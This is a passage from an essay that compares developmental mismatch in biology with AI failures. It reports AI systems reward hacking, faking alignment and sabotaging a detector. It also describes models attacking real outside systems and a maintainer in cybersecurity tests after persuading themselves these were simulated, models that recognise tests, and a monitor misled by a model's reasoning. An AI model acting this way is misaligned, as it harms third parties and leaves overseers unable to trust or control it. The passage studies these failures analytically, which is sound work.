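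Deaths could also have hidden some of the harm. More than a quarter of Leningrad's population died, and if the frailest babies were among them, the survivors would make starvation look less harmful than it was, as with the swifts from crowded nests. The survivors did show one sign of trouble. Obesity raised blood pressure more in people who had starved early in life than in others, which fits the idea that their bodies coped badly with plentiful food, though it doesn't show why.

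Famine studies have had mixed results. *Maternal nutrition and its intergenerational links to non-communicable disease metabolic risk factors* reviewed eleven of them, six Dutch, four Chinese and one from Leningrad. Seven found worse blood pressure, blood fats or glucose regulation in people whose mothers had gone hungry during pregnancy, and four found no difference. According to *Prospective cohort studies of birth weight and risk of obesity*, a study of 7,874 rural adults found that exposure before birth to the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 raised the risk of high blood glucose, and that a rich diet in later life made the effect worse. This is good evidence that plentiful food later in life matters, as we would expect from the invented example of the weak pancreas.

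### Born in bad years

Hayward and Lummaa (2013), in *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis*, used church records from four Finnish farming parishes to look for the missing benefit. They followed people from 1751 to 1877, before modern medicine and birth control, when 42 per cent of people died before the age of 15. They rated each year by the share of infants who died in it and by spring temperature, which affected the rye harvest. To describe each person's early life, they averaged these measures over three years around the birth. They then tested whether people survived better in years that resembled their early life. The analysis covered 4,251 children, 1,028 women and 1,008 men.

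They found no benefit from a match between early and later conditions. Among adults, the effect of a bad year on survival did not depend on conditions around birth. Among children, deaths were highest when those born in cold springs faced another cold spring, the opposite of what we would expect if early conditions prepared them for similar ones later. In warm springs, children born in warm years did slightly worse than those born in cold years, so the prediction also failed when children were well fed. Harvest records from one parish showed the same pattern, with the most child deaths when both early and current harvests were poor.

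These were ordinary good and bad years, but a second study from 2013, by Hayward, Rickard and Lummaa, looked at Finland's great famine of the 1860s. People born in years of poor harvests were less likely to survive the famine, and had fewer children during it, than people born in years of good harvests. Few human studies come as close to making the crucial comparison, and the result favours lasting damage.

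Two things weaken the Finnish evidence. Women's chances of giving birth in a given year did not vary with infant deaths or spring temperature, so the parish study could hardly have detected a reproductive benefit. Hayward and Lummaa also report that the correlation between birth conditions and later ones had broken down by the second year of life. A Finnish baby therefore had almost no information about its later environment, and theory would not predict a benefit from forecasting there. They accept that they can't disprove the hypothesis for this reason. But if most human populations lived with weather and harvests like these, there would have been little selection for forecasting in the foetus, since a forecast that has to hold for decades needs extremely persistent conditions.

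Hayward and Lummaa also describe two smaller tests. In historical Quebec, the best season to be born in depended on whether a person lived in a good or a poor area, and people who later moved between the two lost the advantage. This is a real benefit of matching, but it was a benefit to survival after 60, when natural selection is weak. The other test, a study of Polish women, measured a hormone that makes conception more likely. If being thin at birth had prepared women for a hard life, those born thin should have coped better with heavy physical activity. They did no better at high levels of activity, and at moderate levels they had less of the hormone than women who had been fat at birth.

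### Too much sugar, and other recent evidence

Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) studied the effects of too much sugar early in life in *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life protected against chronic disease*. Britain rationed sugar until September 1953, and consumption roughly doubled almost immediately afterwards. The study compared adults conceived shortly before and shortly after the change. Those who had spent their first thousand days under rationing had about a 35 per cent lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20 per cent lower risk of high blood pressure. They also developed diabetes about four years later and high blood pressure about two years later.

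This is strong evidence about early exposure, because the end of rationing did not depend on any family's habits. If it bears on mismatch, it counts against a simple version of the mismatch hypothesis. The rationed babies were mismatched because they went from little sugar to a lot, yet they were healthier than babies who had plenty throughout. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that rationed Britons had enough to eat, so their babies had no early sign of scarcity.

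A newer study of the Finnish famine, *Mothers facing greater environmental adversity experience increased costs of reproduction* (2025), compared women who lived through it as children, during their reproductive years or later. *The Legacy of the Great Hunger*, a 2026 review, reports that women in the study who were of reproductive age during the famine lost about half a year of life expectancy for each child they had, while those who were growing up did not. The harm came from being hungry and having children at the same time, so the result is not evidence about early forecasts or early damage.

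### What else could link small babies to diabetes?

Lasting damage is the simplest explanation and has the best support. It explains the Dutch results, the rat experiments and the Finns who fared worst after a poor start. The main evidence against it is the null result from Leningrad, although deaths and continued hunger could have hidden the harm. Damage can also occur after birth. *Long term mortality after severe starvation during the siege of Leningrad* found that starvation, or the stress that came with it, may have raised later cardiovascular risk most in people who were at or near puberty. A forecast made in the womb would not explain a greater effect at that age.

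A closely related explanation is that the foetus economises to survive. Natural selection could favour this, unlike plain damage, because a foetus that sacrifices some of its pancreas to keep its brain growing is better off than one that dies. Hayward and Lummaa think such short-term responses deserve more study, because selection is strongest early in life and a foetus can predict the next few months far better than the next few decades. They could not test the idea because they did not analyse deaths in the first year. Direct evidence of a survival benefit in people is still missing, but this explanation requires conditions to stay predictable for much less time than a forecast of adulthood does.

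Genes could also link low birth weight to diabetes without any hunger. Insulin makes a foetus grow, so a gene that reduces insulin's supply or effect could cause both low birth weight and diabetes decades later. *Associations between parental type 2 diabetes risk and offspring birthweight* calls this the *fetal insulin hypothesis* and notes that many genetic variants linked to low birth weight are also associated with a higher risk of diabetes. A mother's diabetes risk genes can instead make her baby larger by raising her blood glucose.

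Genes can't be the whole explanation, because a famine starves foetuses regardless of the genes they carry. *How Can Genetic Studies Help Us to Understand Links Between Birth Weight* adds evidence from identical twins of whom only one had type 2 diabetes. The diabetic twins had, on average, been lighter at birth, despite having the same genes as their siblings. Each pair also shared a mother and the same world outside, so whatever made one twin smaller was not evidence that this twin would grow up in a poorer place.

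Wells doubts that the foetus is learning about the outside world. It learns only what its mother's body passes on, and her body smooths out most shocks. Women who are very short of energy are less likely to conceive, and even extreme famines reduce average birth weight by only about 15 per cent. The mother's interests also differ from the child's. She shares half her genes with each child, so she does best by spreading her resources over several children, while each child would do better with more than its share. Human children depend on their parents for a very long time. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, they don't produce as much food as they eat until about 18. Growth in the womb and in infancy largely sets a child's later size, and therefore how much food the mother will have to find, so she benefits from having a baby she can keep feeding.

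On this view, a small baby has adapted to its mother, whose size and health are a reliable guide to how well she can feed it through childhood. The cue is better than in Gluckman and Hanson's version, and the lag is shorter. Wells also discusses Kuzawa's related idea that a mother's body reflects conditions over many past years, which makes it a steadier cue than present conditions alone. But a child can still become mismatched if it later gets far more food than its mother's body could have provided. The evidence from the famines doesn't distinguish this account from the others, and Wells supports it mainly with theory and facts about human growth.

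Finally, the harm may come from growing too fast after birth. Small babies often gain weight quickly once food is available, which researchers call *catch-up growth*. Wells notes that Dutch famine babies who caught up had a high risk of later disease, while Russian babies who stayed hungry did not. The contrast between the two famines is the main evidence for mismatch, but it supports the catch-up growth explanation equally well.

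The studies of individual children disagree. Adam-Raileanu, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Fetal Growth Restriction and Its Metabolism-Related Long-Term Outcomes*, report that about 85 per cent of growth-restricted babies catch up by the age of two, and that one study found no metabolic harm from catch-up growth at the end of the first year. In one Finnish study, men who were small at birth and at two and then became overweight children had five times the death rate of men who were large at birth and became lean. These groups differed in both size at birth and later growth, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in death rate came from size at birth. Wells thinks the effects of the two are nearly impossible to separate, because rapid growth after birth usually follows slow growth before it. Both may well contribute. Type 2 diabetes requires both weak beta cells and a poor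 response to insulin, and poor growth before birth could weaken the beta cells while rapid growth afterwards could reduce the body's response to insulin.

### The case for a forecast

Gluckman and Hanson have answered many of these objections. With Low, in *Evolutionary and developmental mismatches are consequences of adaptive developmental plasticity in humans* (2019), they divide early responses into two kinds. An immediate adaptive response keeps the foetus alive through a severe challenge and may do harm later. A predictive response occurs when the challenge is too mild to threaten survival. A siege that cut rations to 300 kcal would mostly cause immediate responses, so Leningrad provides little evidence about prediction. But the same reasoning removes much of the support that the Dutch famine gives to prediction, because rations there fell almost as low.

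Ordinary pregnancies would then provide the better evidence for prediction. Hanson and Gluckman (2014), in *Early Developmental Conditioning of Later Health and Disease*, stress that risk changes gradually across the range of birth weights, including weights that no doctor would worry about, which they see as a sign of normal physiology rather than injury. They also describe an experiment in which underfeeding pregnant rats and giving the offspring a high-fat diet affected the offspring's appetite, willingness to exercise, livers and circulation. Many different early treatments in animals produce similar sets of changes. Coordinated changes in appetite, activity and metabolism look more like a strategy than a small pancreas does. But risk would also change gradually if the supply of beta cells varied smoothly with nutrition, and a strategy could serve survival in infancy as easily as success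 in adulthood.

Gluckman and colleagues explain why people who never experienced famine might be mismatched. A mother's body limits the growth of her foetus even in a normal pregnancy, so many babies receive a signal of scarcity and then grow up with plenty of rich food. A failing placenta can produce the same false signal. But a cue that indicates scarcity in most pregnancies, whatever the food supply, has low validity and should be given little weight, which weakens the explanation.

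Hanson and Gluckman reply that selection can favour a prediction that is right less than half the time. This is true when one mistake does more harm than the other, as with the water flea's armour. But if being unprepared for hunger were so dangerous that thrift was nearly always better, every foetus should be thrifty whatever its mother ate. That would be closer to Neel's thrifty genes than to prediction.

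*Placental, Matrilineal, and Epigenetic Mechanisms Promoting Environmentally Adaptive Development* also argues that a predictive response has to help only until an organism has reproduced, because later harm doesn't affect its evolutionary fitness. This is a little overstated for people, since parents and grandparents help children to survive, but late disease certainly has a weaker effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 100 hungry foetuses would reach adulthood without a thrifty response and 60 would with it, and that each survivor has four children. The thrifty response then produces 240 children instead of 200. To cancel that gain, later disease would have to reduce the number of children the thrifty survivors have by a sixth, and diabetes at age 60 is unlikely to do so.

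The calculation shows that natural selection could favour a response that leads to diabetes, but it doesn't show that the response is a forecast. Selection favours thrift there because it helps foetuses survive, and the food supply in adulthood is not a factor. The argument works equally well for the original 1992 hypothesis.

The link between early conditions and later disease is well established by evidence from famines, twins, animal experiments and the end of sugar rationing, but nobody has convincingly shown that people with a poor start do better than others when times stay hard. *Developmental plasticity* reaches a similar conclusion and classes the thrifty phenotype as a hypothesis about constraint. This distinction matters for preventing diabetes. If poor nutrition simply damages the foetus, feeding pregnant women better should help their children wherever they grow up. If poor nutrition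 instead makes the foetus develop in preparation for scarcity, better food in pregnancy could leave a child less prepared for a place that stays poor, and a programme that fed mothers for nine months and then stopped might do some harm. Nothing in the Finnish records suggests that this happens, since children born in good years survived the bad ones at least as well as anyone else.

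## Which AI failures resemble mismatch disease?

Damage from poor early nutrition accounts for most of the facts about diabetes that the thrifty phenotype hypothesis explains by mismatch. Similarly, an AI model that misbehaves in deployment may have learned behavior that suited training but not deployment, or it may be a bad model that would do badly in either setting.

An AI failure resembles mismatch disease if it meets three conditions:

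1. Training favoured the trait behind the failure.
2. The trait does well where deployment resembles training.
3. The trait does harm where deployment differs.

A model that does badly everywhere fails the second condition. Its failure is the counterpart of developmental constraint, as in the flea that starved as a juvenile. In this condition, "well" must mean well by the standards of designers and users. If it meant a high training score, every reward hack would meet the condition.

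As in the crossed test on animals, a fair test compares models with and without the trait in the same setting. By this test, the failure of Park and colleagues' digit classifiers resembles mismatch disease. Classifiers that had learned to rely on texture did better than the others on ordinary pictures but far worse when the texture conflicted with the digit. Few failures of large language models have such clear evidence of mismatch.

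### Confident guessing

Language models often give a confident wrong answer when "I don't know" would be more useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) traces this behavior to two stages of training, and only the later stage produces anything like a mismatch.

In pre-training, a model learns to produce text like its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. For a test that mixes the two equally, the relationship is roughly

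error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Not knowing these facts doesn't help the model in any setting, so it is a constraint.

Later training and testing affect what the model does when it doesn't know. Most widely used tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and none from declining, so it should guess however small p is. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from guessing is then

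p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error loses three points, so a model that is 50 per cent sure can expect to lose a point by guessing.

The water flea in the earlier example also had a threshold for growing spikes, a 40 per cent chance of larvae. If growing spikes unnecessarily had no drawback, the threshold would be zero, and a flea should grow them at the faintest smell of midge. A lineage that evolved under those conditions would do badly in a pond where spikes used up resources.

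Figures OpenAI published with the paper show how much the scoring matters. They compare two models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if each error loses one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, the model that almost always guesses comes out slightly ahead. Once errors count against it, it falls far behind.

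Guessing therefore meets the second and third conditions. When someone is trying to remember the name of a film, a wrong suggestion does no harm, and a model that guesses will help more often than one that declines. But a wrong answer to a nurse's question about a dose could be much worse than no answer.

The first condition is less certain. Kalai and colleagues show that common scoring rules favour guessing, but not how much of any particular model's guessing comes from those rules. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives the condition some support. Before the later stages of training, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched much less closely. Developers can also train a model to decline rather than guess. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, declined nearly every question about events after its cutoff.

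If the argument is right, this failure arises because training and deployment penalize errors differently, and it can occur even when the model is right about the world. A different scoring rule might fix it, but newer training data wouldn't.

### Goals learned from a coincidence

The classic AI example of learning the wrong lesson from a reliable cue comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward, but in training an agent that ran right would always reach it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation*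 when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Another of their games closely resembles the thrifty phenotype. Agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped agents earn more reward. When the researchers provided plenty of keys and few chests, the agents still collected more keys than they could use.

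Both failures meet all three conditions. The evidence is unusually good because the researchers built the training levels and knew exactly what they had changed. They also found that placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because running to the right sometimes failed in those levels.

Coincidences are harder to spot in the training of a language model, which covers a huge variety of tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from other training tasks that did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and started again from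 an earlier copy of the model.

It's debatable whether this was a mismatch. Notes that explain a change to a real reviewer are good practice, and they become clutter only when there is no reviewer. But notes written to persuade a grader to give a higher mark are a reward hack, and Anthropic took these notes as a sign of reward hacking. In the same training run, the model added excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. That habit fails the second condition because the extra disclaimers didn't help anyone in training either.

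### When reward hacking spreads

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, and argues that reward hacking persists in large modern models. It gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so hides things in the wrong cupboards. Like a coding model that tampers with its tests, the robot fails the second condition.

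Reward hacking could still do harm in situations very different from the tasks where it was rewarded. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, tested this. The researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that the tests recorded a success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these cheats.

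At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to score worse on tests of quite different misconduct. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Its detectors were 65 per cent as effective as those of a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

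The documents made cheating easier to discover than usual, so the study shows what can follow from reward hacking, but not how often it does. Anthropic describes a later experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments that had already slipped into its systems, where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. One simulation was based on an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic later reported that the model trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked at all.

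None of this meets the three conditions. Sabotaging a detector was not rewarded in training, so it looks like a by-product, much like the harmful side effects that a gene behind plasticity can have. Even if training favoured a general willingness to do anything for a high score, and the sabotage came from this, that willingness would fail the second condition because it did not serve the designers on the coding tasks either.

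The attempted remedy came closer to a mismatch. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating model ordinary safety training, which consists mostly of conversations. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It had learned to behave well, but only in situations like those it was trained on. Instructions that permitted the cheating during training largely prevented it from spreading to other kinds of misbehaviour.

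### Models that took the internet for a simulation

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where the model could look. A configuration mistake had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed.

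The three models interpreted what they found differently. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with the same name as its fictional target and recognised that it was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model mistook real systems for simulated ones, but stopped after concluding that one was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems, and then accessed a security company's infrastructure. Early on, it had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. One reason it gave was that it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities, although they were genuine. Another was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

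The misreading of the date is the part of the incident most like developmental mismatch. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models tend to treat the end of their training data as the present. This works well just after the cutoff, but a year later the correct date looks like a mistake or a trick. The research model likewise speculated that it was in a sealed, future-dated copy of the world. But these models wrote down several reasons for their conclusions, and nobody has shown that the date was decisive.

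In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had told the models that there was no internet, and they had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. On this account, the incidents were a clear case of mismatch, because the models acted on a false cue and the same actions would have been harmless if the cue had been true. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that only the newest of the three models stopped.

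By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation to *biased reasoning* (the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on) and *recklessness* (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm). It also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, tried repeatedly to abandon the task, and then attacked a third party when the command to quit didn't work.

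### Testing the explanation

If a false belief caused the harm, correcting the belief should prevent it. Researchers can test this on a model more directly than biologists can test a forecast in an animal, because researchers can return to a particular moment in a run, change the evidence, and let the same model continue many times.

Anthropic did this just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the code. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside the test environment just as often as before, in about 45 per cent. Mythos 5 gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the code in 22 per cent of continuations.

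The model could also recognise evidence of a real system when it had no task to finish. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had labelled about 1 per cent that way.

The other two models responded to different kinds of evidence.

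| Model | What it assumed | Effect of further signs of reality | What reliably stopped the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Changed what it wrote, but hardly changed what it did | An outright statement that the host was real |
| Research model | The internet was simulated | Stopped in the incident, but in only 5.5% of replays | Adding a statement to its own reasoning that the target was real |
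| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | None | An instruction that prohibited access |

The research model's decision to stop, which had looked like progress in July, was therefore probably luck. Pressure to finish the task seems to have mattered too. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its original target.

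Opus 4.7 fits the mismatch explanation best, although its mistake was about permission rather than reality. In a properly sealed exercise, anything a model can reach is probably meant for it to attack. Opus 4.7 applied that assumption where it didn't hold. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut its rate of engagement from 69 to 23 per cent. But Opus 4.7 was also careless, because it questioned its permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

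Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of only telling it that it has no access. If a setup mistake gives the model access, the claim that it has none becomes a false cue, but the instruction still applies.

A separate incident shows that this can happen without a false description. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get a real software maintainer, whom it described as a simulated "persona", to accept malicious code.

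Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined that case for AISI. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it kept attacking in 3 of 25 runs.

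Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Noisy evidence should produce some errors in each direction, as it does when water fleas misjudge a pond.

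The wrong explanation could also have weakened safeguards. Anthropic ran one of its existing language-model monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because the claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well as the model.

These tests are limited because most continuations start from a record that already contains many bad actions, which may itself encourage more, and because other AI models have to invent the results of each new action. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently but doesn't appear to have published any findings on them yet.

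### Have newer models improved?

Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran each model 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. This was correct, which makes the results hard to interpret. The AI that ran the exercises was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

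Järviniemi and colleagues found a larger improvement in their own 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Among OpenAI's models the rate rose, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated.

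The improvement in Claude may not carry over to real use. In just 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. If they are only better at recognising tests, their good behaviour would itself be a possible case of mismatch, since it would fail where deployment doesn't look like a test. Survivor bias causes a similar problem in animal studies, where a group can look healthier without any change in what researchers wanted to measure.

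### Did training favour the excuse?

During training, a model that assumed its environment was simulated would often have been right. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards that assumption when they are uncertain. It found cases in which Mythos 5 used the assumption to excuse bad behaviour. In one, the model needed to buy a ticket but had no card of its own, so it used a colleague's card and justified this on the grounds that the environment was only a sandbox.

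But there's no clear sign that training rewarded the excuse. In the computer and website tasks where it was most common, Mythos 5 used it to justify reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.65 per cent of episodes early in training and 0.14 per cent late. If the excuse had raised the model's score, it should have become more common. This measure counts only bad acts the model justified this way, so training could still have strengthened the underlying assumption that nothing is real.

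A missing part of training may explain more, which would make this failure more like a nutrient deficiency than a wrong forecast. Anthropic had built some tasks that could not be completed properly and rewarded a model for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Researchers later took a copy from midway through training and trained it further on more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

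Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have worked for direct questions but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. When they asked the model whether an attack would do harm, it often answered correctly, then attacked anyway when it resumed the task. This would be a mismatch affecting the good behaviour learned in training, like the one MacDiarmid and colleagues found after safety training on conversations. AISI could not test this explanation because it lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

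### Can bad behaviour sustain itself?

An AI model could also misbehave persistently without any change between training and use. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) derives such behaviour from a wrong model of the world. It uses Berk-Nash rationalizability, a theory from economics that describes agents who act sensibly on beliefs that can't be entirely true.

The agent in this theory goes round a loop. It acts, sees what happens, adopts whichever of its possible world models fits the results best, and then chooses the best action according to that model. The theory measures the misfit between a world model and reality by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

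D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y)/m(y))

where q(y) is the true probability of an outcome y, m(y) is its probability according to the world model, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. D is zero if the two match exactly. The agent is *misspecified* if, for some action, even the best world model available to it has a D above zero.

Suppose an assistant can either agree with users' mistakes or correct them, and it earns a reward when users approve. It can represent only two possible worlds, and neither is the true one.

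| | Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 80% | 30% |
| World B | 40% | 70% |
| The truth | 70% | 90% |

An assistant that always agrees sees 70 per cent approval. D is lower for World A (0.03) than for World B (0.18), so the assistant adopts World A, where agreeing is the better choice, and goes on agreeing. It would earn more approval by correcting people, but it never finds this out because it never corrects anyone. An assistant that starts by correcting people sees 90 per cent approval, adopts World B and goes on correcting them. Both habits are stable, and which one develops depends on how the assistant behaves at the start.

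Raising the true approval for corrections to 100 per cent would not help the first assistant, because it never corrects anyone. This illustrates why Xu and colleagues argue that safety depends more on an agent's beliefs than on the size of its rewards. Some agents never settle on one behaviour. If the true figures were 45 and 35 per cent, agreeing would produce evidence for World B and correcting would produce evidence for World A, so the assistant would keep switching between agreeing and correcting.

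Xu and colleagues apply the theory to flattery, invented facts and strategic deception, and report that experiments on six families of language models matched its predictions. They conclude that developers should shape what a model can believe, not only what they reward it for.

These traps are not mismatches under the three conditions, because the theory assumes an environment that never changes, and the assistant that always agrees does worse than it could have from the beginning. The theory also concerns an agent that keeps learning from the results of its own actions, which fits training, or perhaps a long conversation, better than a deployed model with fixed weights. Showing that a habit is rationalizable also establishes only that some set of beliefs would sustain it, not that a real model has those beliefs. The forecasting version of the thrifty phenotype hypothesis had the same weakness.

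Mythos 5's failure resembles this kind of trap but has a different cause. Mythos 5 assumed that the internet was simulated, acted on that assumption, and took the results as further signs of a simulation. The agent in the theory follows the evidence except that it can't represent the truth, whereas Mythos 5 could represent a real internet. Copies of it that saw the same evidence without the task usually recognised that the internet was real.

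## Which ways of coping with unreliable forecasts carry over to AI?

Many AI failures come from misleading or outdated evidence, a problem organisms also face, though better evidence alone would probably not have kept Mythos 5 out of trouble. In an evolutionary model by Botero and colleagues (2015), the predictability and timescale of environmental change determine which of four responses evolves: reversible plasticity, irreversible plasticity, bet-hedging, or *adaptive tracking*, in which a population's genes follow the environment over generations. AI developers have versions of all four. Unlike an embryo, they can also decide what signals a model gets from its early experience and where people use it afterwards.

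### Hedging when every copy makes the same mistake

*Bet-hedging* (Starrfelt and Kokko, 2012) explains the idea with an annual plant for which dry and wet years are equally common. A *conservative* bet-hedger produces only generalist offspring, which do tolerably well in any year. A *diversified* bet-hedger produces some offspring suited to dry years and others suited to wet ones. In the table, the diversified plant makes 44 per cent of its offspring for dry years. The numbers are relative success, and the last column shows what happens to 100 plants over one dry year and one wet year.

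| Plant | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 100 plants after both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 | 58 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 60 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 62 |
| Diversified | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 63 |

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two years' results. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, and it better describes a lineage's growth because one year's survivors are the next year's parents. The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean, but the diversified plant leaves more descendants in the long run. If the two started in equal numbers, the diversified plants would outnumber the specialists by about 70 per cent after ten years of each kind.

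*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* points out that playing it safe counts as hedging only if it lowers an individual's expected result. A water flea that grows armour when the chance of predatory larvae is 45 per cent isn't hedging, because armour gives it more offspring on average.

Plants can hedge and forecast at once. A desert annual has one chance to reproduce, and a seed that germinates before a severe drought dies. The best fraction of seeds to germinate therefore equals the probability of no drought, given the cue. *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2013) describes a desert where the chance of drought is 20 per cent after a good germination season and 60 per cent after a poor one. A lineage there does best if 80 per cent of its seeds germinate in a good season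 and 40 per cent in a poor one.

Desert rain is patchy, however. Suppose that 20 per cent of seeds get poor rain in a good season and 40 per cent get good rain in a poor one. If each seed germinates only when it gets good rain, 80 per cent germinate in a good season and 40 per cent in a poor one, as before. Good rain now gives a seed only a two-in-three chance of escaping drought, but the lineage does just as well, because the extra errors fall on different seeds in the same year.

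Errors do much more harm when a whole generation makes them together. Suppose an organism leaves 2 offspring after following a correct cue, 0.1 after following a wrong one, and 1 if it ignores the cue. The cue is right seven times in ten. If each individual gets its own independent cue, the lineage grows by 43 per cent a generation. If the whole generation gets the same cue, the lineage shrinks by about 19 per cent a generation in the long run, even though the cue is just as accurate.

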